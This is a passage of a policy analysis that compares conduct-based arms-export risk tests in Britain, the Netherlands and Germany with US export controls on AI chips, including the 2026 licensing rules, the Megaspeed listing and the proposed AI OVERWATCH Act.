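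The European Union's Common Position 2008/944, which binds member states, has a lower threshold. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* amended it in April 2025, but Dutch ministers still apply a "clear risk" threshold. They told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that they refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the goods can be used in such violations. Britain's licensing criteria of December 2021 use nearly the same words, ruling out a licence where ministers see a clear risk that the goods "might be used to commit or facilitate" a grave breach of humanitarian law. "Clear" requires good evidence of the risk, though "might" suggests that misuse need not be probable.

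Suppose officials have good evidence for a 30% chance that a buyer will use a shipment of bombs in an unlawful attack. The table shows how the tests would probably apply.

| Test | Threshold | Result at a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6 | "Knowledge" that the arms "would be used" in atrocities | No prohibition |
| Article 7, as Al-Haq reads it | "Overriding risk", meaning more likely than not | No prohibition |
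| Article 7, as the British government reads it | "Overriding risk", weighed against benefits to peace and security | Depends on the benefits |
| EU Common Position and British criteria | "Clear risk" of use in a serious violation | Probably a refusal |

At a 60% risk, Al-Haq's reading of Article 7 would forbid the export whatever the benefits, while the British government could still approve it.

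### Britain suspends licences but exempts the F-35

The F-35 is a combat aircraft that eight partner nations, including the United States and Britain, build and maintain. Israel is a customer, not a partner, and draws spare parts from a shared stock called the Global Spares Pool. Britain makes components such as ejection seats and tail sections. It supplies more components than any other partner except the United States and is the only source of many critical parts.

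British officials began reviewing export licences for Israel on 9 October 2023, two days after the Hamas attack. They collected reports from aid groups, the media and the Israeli government, though much of the evidence was contested and Israel limited what it shared. In June 2024 they still thought Israel was committed to complying with humanitarian law, but in July they concluded that it was not, mainly because of its treatment of detainees and the war's effects on civilians, including damage to water and sanitation.

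The US State Department had complained of similar gaps in its evidence that May and let transfers continue. The British test was easier to meet because officials only had to judge Israel's general commitment to the law and the resulting risk. The foreign secretary told the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, that he could only conclude there was a clear risk.

On 2 September 2024 Reynolds suspended 30 licences for items that Israel might use in Gaza, according to the International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*. Officials had also offered him the option of halting everything for the Israeli armed forces, but described it as a political signal that went beyond the clear-risk test.

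Reynolds exempted components for the F-35 programme unless the exporter could identify them as going to Israel. The defence secretary had advised that Britain could not withhold parts from Israel without disrupting supplies to every F-35 country, which would harm NATO's defences and American confidence in Britain. Officials told Reynolds that exempting the parts would depart from the licensing criteria. They noted that the 2021 statement introducing the criteria allows ministers to announce to Parliament "specific measures" for specific cases.

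The carve-out, as the British called it, worked like an American waiver. Reynolds accepted that the risk met the threshold, then let the exports continue for reasons of national security. The power is looser than most American waiver powers because the 2021 sentence sets no standard for using it and no expiry date. Reynolds did have to tell Parliament, and he did so the same day. His reason was also better than those behind many American waivers, since he was protecting a supply chain that other countries depended on rather than rewarding Israel's usefulness as a partner.

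### The Al-Haq judgment

Al-Haq had sued in December 2023 over the government's refusals to suspend licences, and after the September decision it challenged the F-35 exemption instead. The group says its lawsuit contributed to the partial suspension, according to the Gulf Daily News' *Court rejects NGO’s challenge over F-35 parts to Israel*. It may have, since a hearing was due in October 2024, but the judgment attributes the suspension to officials' new assessment of Israel.

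Males and Steyn held a four-day hearing in May 2025 and refused Al-Haq permission to bring the claim on 30 June. English courts do not normally interpret a treaty unless Parliament has made it part of domestic law, and Parliament has not done that with the Arms Trade Treaty. They make an exception when they must interpret a treaty to settle a question of domestic law, a link lawyers call a "domestic foothold". Al-Haq argued that it had one, because the government promises in the first British criterion to refuse licences that would breach the treaty and because Reynolds had declared the carve-out consistent with international law.

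The argument failed. HSF Kramer's *An affirmation of orthodox principles*, a law firm's note on the case, concludes that such footholds will be hard to establish in national security and foreign policy. Ruling on the treaties would also have required the judges to decide disputed facts about Israel's conduct in Gaza. In their view, Reynolds faced a "blunt choice" between accepting the carve-out and leaving the F-35 programme, and they held that the choice belonged to ministers, who answer to Parliament.

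An appeal also failed. According to the Court of Appeal's press summary, *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025), Reynolds had not claimed to apply the licensing criteria when he made the carve-out, so two of Al-Haq's three remaining grounds were unarguable. This gives ministers an awkward incentive to set the criteria aside openly, which leaves judges less to review, rather than risk misapplying them and having to defend their reading in court.

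### The Dutch courts and the same aircraft

The Netherlands has one of three regional warehouses for American-owned F-35 parts, according to Castanet's *Dutch high court orders government to reevaluate license*. In 2016, a minister issued a general licence that let the warehouse supply F-35 countries, including Israel, without applying for each shipment. Opinio Juris' *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* (2025) explains that the parts need a licence because a Dutch regulation, the Strategic Equipment Decree, treats them as military goods.

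After the war in Gaza began, the Dutch government reviewed the licence and kept it. According to a later government letter, the review considered whether foreign-policy or security interests counted against the deliveries, as the licence provided. Oxfam Novib and two other rights groups then asked the courts to stop the exports. They lost at first, but on 12 February 2024 the appeal court in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use its F-35s in serious violations of humanitarian law, and ordered the state to stop the exports to Israel.

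The minister complied by excluding Israel from the licence, but the government appealed. The Government of the Netherlands' *State lodges appeal in cassation against judgment on distribution of F-35 parts* (2024) argued that Israel needed F-35s against threats from Iran, Yemen, Syria and Lebanon, and that allies had to be able to rely on the Netherlands. The government's lawyers also said a ban would be pointless because the United States would deliver the parts by another route.

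On 3 October 2025 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) gave each side part of what it wanted. The court held that:

- the minister may reassess a licence when circumstances change, but has no duty to do so
- a minister who does reassess must apply the clear-risk test, and must stop the exports if the risk is clear
- judges may not assess the risk themselves, so the appeal court had gone too far
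- the minister had to reassess the licence within six weeks, and the claimants could challenge the result in court

The first point leaves a large gap, because a minister could avoid the test by never reopening an old licence. The treaty's wording supports the court, since Article 7 requires an assessment "prior to authorization". But a licence with no end date then depends on officials' 2016 judgement about Israel. *De Hoge Raad over de F-35-uitvoer naar Israël*, a peer-reviewed article on the ruling, says one of the fundamental questions the case raises is whether open or general licences in multinational defence projects are legally valid. Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025) criticises the judges for focusing much more on the wording of the treaty and the Common Position than on their purpose, but agrees that civil courts should show restraint on foreign policy and security.

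The government said within hours that resuming the exports would be "unreasonable" in the circumstances, according to TRT World's *Netherlands keeps F-35 parts ban on Israel despite court ruling*. A ceasefire began in Gaza a week later. In the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), a letter to parliament of 14 November, ministers wrote that one month was too short to judge whether the ceasefire would last. They kept Israel excluded and promised another review within six months. That review, in mid-May 2026, left the exclusion in place, and the next was due by mid-November, according to the Dutch government's *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026).

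The Netherlands stayed in the F-35 programme throughout and kept supplying its other customers. This does not necessarily undermine the British case for a carve-out, because the Dutch warehouse sends parts to a known destination, while British factories supply a common pool and assembly lines in three countries. Britain also stopped the parts it could identify as going to Israel. The foreign minister and De Vries, the state secretary for foreign affairs, told parliament that the Dutch decision might lead others to see the Netherlands as a less reliable partner.

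### Germany's halt by announcement

Germany is the second-largest arms exporter to Israel after the United States. On 8 August 2025, after Israel's security cabinet approved a plan to take control of Gaza City, Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced that his government would not authorise exports of military equipment that Israel could use in Gaza "until further notice". He didn't need a new law or a formal finding that Israel had broken an existing one.

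The halt exempted weapons that Berlin thought Israel needed against attacks from abroad. Yet the economy ministry approved no arms exports to Israel between 8 August and 12 September, according to DW. Officials may have applied the halt more widely than Merz had announced, but five weeks is too short to be sure.

On 17 November the government announced that it would lift the halt a week later and return to case-by-case review. Rinke (2025) reports that the decision depended on the ceasefire holding and on large-scale humanitarian aid. The government did not specify a number of aid trucks or an automatic consequence if either condition was not met. DW noted that the ceasefire was already being broken regularly and that Israeli strikes had killed hundreds of Palestinians since it began.

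The Dutch letter reached parliament three days before the German announcement. Both governments are bound by the EU Common Position and were considering the same ceasefire, but the Dutch government thought it too new to rely on, while the German government thought it had stabilised. The Dutch decision concerned parts for only one type of combat aircraft, and Germany could still refuse individual licences, but the contrast suggests that the words "clear risk" leave a government a good deal of choice.

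Several groups had filed constitutional complaints against the German government over its arms exports, according to JURIST's *Legal and humanitarian concerns emerge as Germany resumes arms export to Israel* (2025). But Merz imposed and lifted the halt by executive decision.

### Who could enforce the test?

| | United Kingdom | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stopped** | 30 licences for items usable in Gaza | F-35 parts for Israel | New licences for items usable in Gaza |
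| **Who stopped it** | Business secretary | Appeal court, then the government | Chancellor |
| **Legal challenge** | Judges refused permission to sue over the carve-out | Rights groups won an order to reassess | Constitutional complaints over arms exports |
| **F-35 exception** | Parts not identified as going to Israel | None for Israel | Not part of the halt |
| **How it ends** | Minister decides | Reassessment under the clear-risk test | The government lifted it in November 2025 |

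Rights groups got further in court in Britain and the Netherlands than most American plaintiffs, whose cases tend to fail over standing or the political question doctrine. The Dutch Supreme Court noted that the treaty and the Common Position partly aim to protect individual civilians, which probably helped groups suing on civilians' behalf.

Dutch and British judges both refused to assess the size of the risk themselves, but they differed over whether they could make a minister apply the clear-risk test. The main reason seems to be the test's legal status in each country. The Dutch decree makes the grounds for refusal in the treaty and the Common Position binding in domestic law. Britain's Export Control Act only requires ministers to "have regard to" official guidance, which contains the test.

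The same difference determines how much room ministers have to grant a waiver. Reynolds could weigh the future of the F-35 programme against the risk in Gaza. The Dutch government says that, after the Supreme Court's ruling, a minister reassessing a licence may not consider wider foreign-policy interests. A legislature that wants the test to bind ministers would therefore do better to put it in the law.

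### Risk tests and automatic cut-offs compared

A risk test can prevent the first abuse. If a government with a clean record wants heavy bombs to fight rebels in crowded towns, officials can refuse, whereas a cut-off would not apply until after the bombing. A risk test also requires less proof, as the British decision showed, and lets officials block only the items likely to cause harm.

The test works less well when the supplier wants the recipient to punish offenders. If an army massacred villagers last year and has since replaced its commander, officials might reasonably decide that the risk has fallen and license new rifles. The State Department's Leahy law, by contrast, would bar US-funded aid to the unit responsible until its government took effective steps to bring the offenders to justice.

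A prediction is also easier to dispute than an event. British officials took almost eleven months to move from their first review to a suspension, although Merz showed that a government can act much faster if it wants to. An automatic cut-off avoids this delay only if its trigger is hard to deny, as the nuclear tests of 1998 were. If officials must first find a "consistent pattern" of abuse, they can delay for just as long.

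Neither approach seems likely to change a determined recipient's conduct. A risk test gives the recipient less to aim for than a well-drafted cut-off, because it sets no fixed list of steps that would restore supplies. In November 2026, more than two and a half years after the F-35 parts stopped, the Dutch cabinet admitted that international pressure on Israel had not produced the "desired behavioural change", according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch cabinet admits pressure on Israel has failed to deliver enough change* (2026). If the United States supplied the same parts by another route, as Dutch lawyers had predicted, the Dutch ban had very little effect on Israel. The ban did keep the Netherlands from contributing to the air strikes, which is the purpose a risk test serves best.

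Existing licences are the hardest problem. Officials can stall a new application, but an open-ended licence continues until someone reopens it. The Dutch government now voluntarily reviews its F-35 licence every six months. A law could require such reviews and make the licence lapse if officials missed one.

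## How are AI chip exports tied to conduct today?

Chips for training and running AI models are dual-use goods, so American companies export them under licences from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The cut-offs that Congress wrote for abusive governments mostly do not cover these licences. Section 502B, for example, covers dual-use licences only for crime-control and detection equipment, and the bureau controls AI chips mainly on other grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 leaves nearly all the conditions to regulations, which the bureau can rewrite without a vote in Congress or advance notice.

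### Why the chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the main chip controls in October 2022. It justified them by the chips' role in military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses, according to Just Security's *New US Semiconductor Export Controls Signify Dramatic Shift in Tech Relations*. A year later, BIS (2023) again cited advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. Engineers train large AI models on thousands of these chips linked together, and an army or police force could use the same hardware to design weapons or search camera footage.

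The bureau responded to these worries with rules based on location and ownership. An exporter needs a licence if the buyer is in China or has its headquarters there, whatever the buyer has done. In October 2023 the bureau extended the licence requirement to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, after it saw Chinese organisations obtaining restricted items through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). By late 2026 the requirement covered about 40 countries, plus companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

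### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau announced a worldwide system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, also added controls on the most advanced AI models themselves. For chips, it sorted countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips without a licence.
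- A middle tier, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE, could usually get licences up to a national cap on computing power.
- China, Russia, Iran and other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial.

A country's tier depended on its identity, but a company could earn a larger allocation through its conduct. American and allied companies could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A company from a middle-tier country could apply for a national authorisation, which could permit more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for that whole country, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls*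 (2025). To qualify, the company had to tighten its compliance and reassess its business with embargoed countries.

The bureau introduced this kind of authorisation for data centres in 2024. According to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*, applicants had to disclose their current and potential customers, report to the bureau and accept on-site inspections by American officials, and their governments might also have to give assurances.

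None of the Diffusion Rule's conditions were really tested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, but the bureau did not formally remove it until November 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). For those eighteen months, exporters had to rely on an announcement that contradicted the published regulations.

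### The January 2026 rule for China

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but American AI companies still used it. The Bureau of Industry and Security had applied a presumption of denial to such sales. On 15 January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for exports to China or Macau of the H200, AMD's equivalent MI325X, and weaker chips.

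To qualify for this review, the exporter must supply nine certifications. Under the arms statutes, the president or a cabinet secretary does the certifying, rather than the company that wants to make the sale. Five of the certifications concern the recipient's behaviour, and most of the rest concern American supply.

| Subject | What the exporter must certify or supply |
|---|---|
| **Recipient's behaviour** | No military, intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use |
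| | Customer screening to keep barred users from renting the chips |
| | A list of remote users linked to eight named countries, including China and Russia |
| | Limits on passing on AI models trained on the chips |
| | Physical security at the site |
| **American supply** | Number of units already shipped to US customers |
| | No delay to US orders and no diversion of factory capacity from US customers |
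| | Exports to China and Macau of no more than 50% of US shipments |
| **The chip** | Performance figures, confirmed by an independent laboratory before export |

The limits on transferring AI models resemble arms buyers' promise not to transfer weapons to anyone else. If a Chinese cloud company rents H200s to a customer who trains a model on them, the company needs the bureau's permission to transfer that model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to a user not named in the licence. None of the nine certifications mentions human rights, although the bar on listed parties could exclude a company that the Commerce Department had put on its Entity List over abuses.

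The 50% cap limits the total computing power of a product sold to China and Macau to half of that sold for use in the United States since the product's launch. If American customers have received a million H200s, exporters can send up to half a million to China. A Chinese buyer's conduct, good or bad, does not change this limit. The limit rises with every American sale, which matters if total computing power counts for more than the quality of each chip, as John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, argued in December in a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

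The independent laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application, but it does not examine the buyer. If the bureau withdraws a laboratory's approval, exporters who use that laboratory automatically lose access to case-by-case review until they choose another. The rule has no such automatic penalty for a buyer that breaks its screening promises, so officials decide the consequences.

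### What the licensing records show

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the 2018 Act to release confidential licensing records. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested for Chinese buyers, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

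Four of the buyers, with 31% of the approved chips between them, are on a Pentagon list of companies it links to the Chinese military.

| Company | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list since |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 |

Eastland and Ford note in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that only Tencent was formally on the Pentagon's list when Commerce approved the licences. The Pentagon had added the other three firms in February but soon withdrew that version of the list. The January rule relies on Commerce's own lists and definitions, and being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself bar exports to a company. The Pentagon can therefore name a company as a military concern while Commerce licenses chips to it.

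The department approved only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba wanted, but approved all the chips Tencent, Baidu and BYD asked for, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia then recorded $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the three months to October, before it halted all shipments there. Business Today reports that China did not allow the purchases until the previous quarter, so China may have delayed the chips for longer than the US conditions did.

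### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. The bureau had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. It reversed that position with an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (RIN 0694-AK50), which was released on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later.

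Sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre requires a licence if the sender knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Total processing performance measures computing power based on the manufacturer's specifications. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100 or H200 chips would exceed the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications case by case.

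The rule also covers chips already in a data centre. If the operator starts to provide more than the threshold, the change of use counts as a new transfer and needs authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already served such companies on this scale got 90 days to obtain a licence.

The bureau also claims that a 2023 rule has always covered data centres where a company from one of these countries uses more than half the computing power. Suppose a data centre in Norway has 1,000 H200s. If it rents 800 to a Chinese company, it provides about 12.7 million units and crosses the new threshold. If it rents 700, it provides 11.1 million and stays below the threshold, but the 2023 rule would still cover it on the bureau's reading, because the Chinese company uses 70% of the computing power.

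An exporter must find out how a data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not explain, the bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt first. This presumption may be the most important change for sellers. In the State Department's May 2024 report on Israel, by contrast, missing information favoured the recipient.

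The trigger still depends mostly on who the customer is. A Chinese hospital group that trains a diagnostic model counts towards the threshold just as a missile laboratory would, and the bureau does not need to show that either did anything wrong. The data centre's conduct matters more than its customers' because it can keep its supply by limiting how much it rents to these companies and proving that it checks this. The rule excludes data centres in the United States. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, if the exporter reports it.

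The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce also threatened import restrictions and Entity List designations where countries tolerate evasion. This threat concerns governments' conduct, but Commerce is not obliged to carry it out.

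It is uncertain whether the bureau has the power to do all this. It had supported a bill that would have let it control remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt the rule's statutory basis. The bureau can argue that it regulates where chips go and how people use them, and that the 2018 Act already covers both. This argument is stronger for new deliveries than for chips that a foreign company already owns and starts renting to someone else.

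### Megaspeed and the Entity List

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's main sanction for suspected misconduct by a named company. Although a significant risk is enough for a listing, the department took about two years to list Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer that American authorities suspected of diverting chips to China:

- **2024:** American authorities opened an investigation.
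- **May 2025:** Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list.
- **Late 2025:** The case passed to the Justice Department.
- **29 October 2026:** The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive.
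- **23 November 2026:** Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

The dates come from Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) and Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and China calls the spying accusations groundless.

Nvidia stopped selling to the company seventeen months before the government required licences for sales to it. Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that in April 2026, during those seventeen months, Nvidia applied to sell more than 40,000 H200s to a Chinese company with ties to Megaspeed and Alice Huang.

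A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. A listing can warn a suspect during a criminal investigation, so officials sometimes have good reason to delay it. But American and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang in 2025, so secrecy can hardly explain the delay after that. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the listing came only after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and members of both parties had complained in public.

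Diplomacy may explain part of the delay. Commerce had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025. To avoid tension with Beijing, the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. After trade talks with China, Commerce also suspended for a year a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The list gives the executive the room to bargain that it wants from arms legislation, and no deadline forces it to act on suspicious conduct.

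The listing may also have a gap. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council export controls official, objected that the listing omitted a provision extending American rules to foreign-made products, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). He argued that Megaspeed could therefore still buy AI chips made abroad unless American rules covered them for another reason. The new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand may be such a reason.

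### The deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of chips equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors to each of two companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which officials did not describe. The wider agreements with the two governments included terms against diverting technology to foreign adversaries.

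G42 had already promised to divest from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, which cleared the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft, and Humain had publicly pledged not to buy Huawei equipment. Access to American chips may therefore have changed the recipients' behaviour, which the arms cut-offs against Turkey and Pakistan mostly failed to do. But the United States asked less of the companies. G42 could replace its Chinese suppliers with better-equipped American ones, while Turkey would have had to give up territory.

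In July 2026 the bureau moved the UAE into a more favourable group of countries. It kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempted approved recipients, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). The approved recipients include Emirati government agencies, among them the armed forces, and eight American technology companies. Other Emirati companies can apply, and officials consider their compliance record. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 got approval for 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again. If nobody acts, their exemption ends in April 2027. The time limit does not apply to the armed forces.

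Neither deal's published terms mention human rights or the war in Sudan. The UAE denies accusations of arming the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. Baker McKenzie (2026) summarises the bureau's stated reasons for the July rule as the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, its role in the American campaign against Iran, its commitment to export controls and its commercial ties. Some terms remain secret, so it is not established whether American negotiators raised Sudan privately. Because Sudan is under an American arms embargo, the November rule restricts how much computing power a data centre can rent to Sudanese companies, but it contains no matching restriction on a foreign government accused of arming one side of the war.

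### Who checks the promises?

Critics argue that officials accept too much on trust. Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as low in every application in the released records, according to Dhar. Many of Nvidia's applications named companies that might install the chips in data centres. New York Times reporters visited the Chinese offices of two of these companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, and found them empty. Nobody there had heard of either firm. McGuire questioned whether Commerce had done any serious national security review before approving the sales.

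The administration replies that the January rule added significant security requirements and that officials now judge each application on its merits. The rule also commits the bureau to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant certifications. Nvidia says its approvals followed a review of more than six months and came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The cut in Alibaba's request supports the claim about volumes but does not show that anyone inspected the company's data centres. A site visit would have revealed an empty office.

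Arguably, these installers were only possible intermediaries, and few chips had reached China before Nvidia halted its shipments. But the January rule requires most of the evidence about the buyer before export, when there is no conduct to inspect. Whether a data centre keeps military users out becomes clear only once it is running. Nvidia has since begun to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, and bills in Congress would write stricter chip controls into law. Location checks can reveal that a chip has moved from Singapore to China, but not that a barred customer is using a chip in Singapore over the internet.

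## What would a statutory cut-off for AI chips change?

The AI OVERWATCH Act would set limits on AI chip exports by statute, so a later administration could not remove them by rewriting a regulation. It would ban sales of the most powerful chips to China and a few other countries. For weaker chips such as Nvidia's H200, the Commerce Department would have to certify several things about the sale and give Congress 30 days' notice before approving a licence. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach a version of the Act to the annual defence bill.

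Brian Mast introduced the Act in the House in December 2025. In June 2026 he offered a longer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the defence bill. The Senate later changed some of its most important wording, but the amendment shows how a strict version would work.

### Two classes of chip

The amendment sorts data-centre chips mainly by total processing performance, the measure Commerce also uses in its rule on overseas data centres. A chip is "covered" if it scores at least 4,800, and "restricted" if it scores at least 21,000. An H200 scores about 15,800, so it is covered but not restricted. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer, are restricted. Other thresholds apply to smaller chips that are powerful for their size, and chips with very fast memory count as covered.

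A chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 is restricted if it meets the lower processing thresholds. Nvidia could therefore get a licence to sell China the H200 but not a new chip half as powerful. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, explains that this rule stops companies from designing products to fall just below a limit, as Nvidia did with its earlier H20 chip.

Commerce "shall deny all licenses" for restricted chips to buyers in countries of concern, with no waiver. The amendment defines these countries as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and any other arms-embargoed country that the Secretary of State designates. The denial does not depend on a finding that the buyer did anything wrong, so officials cannot keep exports going by delaying a finding, as they have with arms. But this also means that a Chinese company could not gain access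 to these chips by behaving well.

### Thirty days' notice and a vote

For covered chips, Commerce would have to send two congressional committees the licence application and the proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it. The committees would see the buyer's name, the number of chips, every licence condition and the analysis behind the certifications. Mast released the November 2026 records at least six months after Commerce had approved the licences. The requirement would apply to chip sales of any value, whereas Congress is notified of arms sales only above a minimum value.

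Congress could block the licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days, though the president could veto it, as with arms sales. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure, so Congress would have to pass the resolution in about two and a half weeks to leave any time for an override. A resolution that became law later would still bind the department, but the chips might already have shipped.

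The notice period doubles to 60 days for licences submitted between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress takes its summer recess. As drafted, the longer period applies only to the notice, and the separate clause on the joint resolution still sets a 30-day limit. If Commerce gave notice on 1 August, it could not issue the licence until the end of September, but the time for a resolution would run out on 31 August, while most members were away.

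The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), included the Senate's fast-track procedure for arms sales, which lets a single senator force a vote. The June amendment removed that procedure. Without it, party leaders could stop a resolution by never scheduling a vote, and the clause would add little to Congress's ordinary power to pass a law. Letting the committees see each licence early would probably matter more, since members have influenced arms sales mostly through questions and informal holds.

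### Could anyone certify a Chinese buyer?

The central certification concerns the buyer's conduct. Commerce would have to certify that the export has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the end user "has not, does not, and will not" directly or indirectly support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern. It would also have to certify that the US government has "no information indicating" such support.

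The second requirement, which the original bill lacked, is stricter than anything in the arms laws. Even the Leahy laws require credible information, but here the information does not have to be credible, so one doubtful intelligence report could be enough to block a sale.

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD would almost certainly fail the test, because they are on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to the Chinese military, and that list is information the US government holds. An unlisted company might pass based on its record so far. But a cloud company that rents computing power to a police bureau supports surveillance, and a firm that supplies an army contractor supports the army indirectly.

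"Will not" is harder still. If a country has a law that makes companies help its security services, Commerce must explain how the licence conditions deal with that threat. Congress evidently had China in mind. A company can promise to refuse an order to help, but no American licence condition can protect it from its own government if it refuses. Khawam cites the CNAS analysts Janet Egan and James Sanders, who found that even the current rule's weaker certifications face "significant verification challenges", because buyers can redirect chips once they are inside China.

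An official who wanted to approve a sale could still look for a loophole in the wording. The certification covers "mechanisms for ensuring" good conduct, and the official could argue that audits and a signed promise qualify, whatever the buyer later does. State Department lawyers found a similar loophole in the word "possess" when Pakistan was one component short of a bomb. The requirement to have no adverse information is harder to get around, because the intelligence agencies could contradict a false certification, and the Director of National Intelligence can add a separate assessment to the file.

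The buyer's conduct might not decide whether a licence is granted, because Commerce would also have to certify that the licence would not harm the American lead over the buyer's country in installed computing power. Suppose the United States had computing power equal to 20 million H200s and China had two million, a ratio of ten to one. A licence for 500,000 chips would cut the ratio to eight to one, however the buyer used them. Read literally, this certification would rule out any large sale to China. Two more certifications would cover US national security and the supply of chips to American customers.

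A Chinese company that had once worked for the army could not regain eligibility either, because the phrase "has not" sets no time limit and the amendment contains no procedure for restoration. The amendment would therefore give the company no reason to give up its military contracts. A rule that covered only the previous five years, for example, would give it a reason to do so.

### Conduct or nationality?

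| Part of the June amendment | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| **Licence requirement** | Where the buyer or its ultimate parent is based |
| **Ban on restricted chips** | Where the buyer is based, and the chip's performance and launch date |
| **End-user certification** | The buyer's past, present and future conduct |
| **Other three certifications** | Effects on American supply, computing lead and security |
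| **Exemption for trusted American companies** | Their ownership, security and customer checks |

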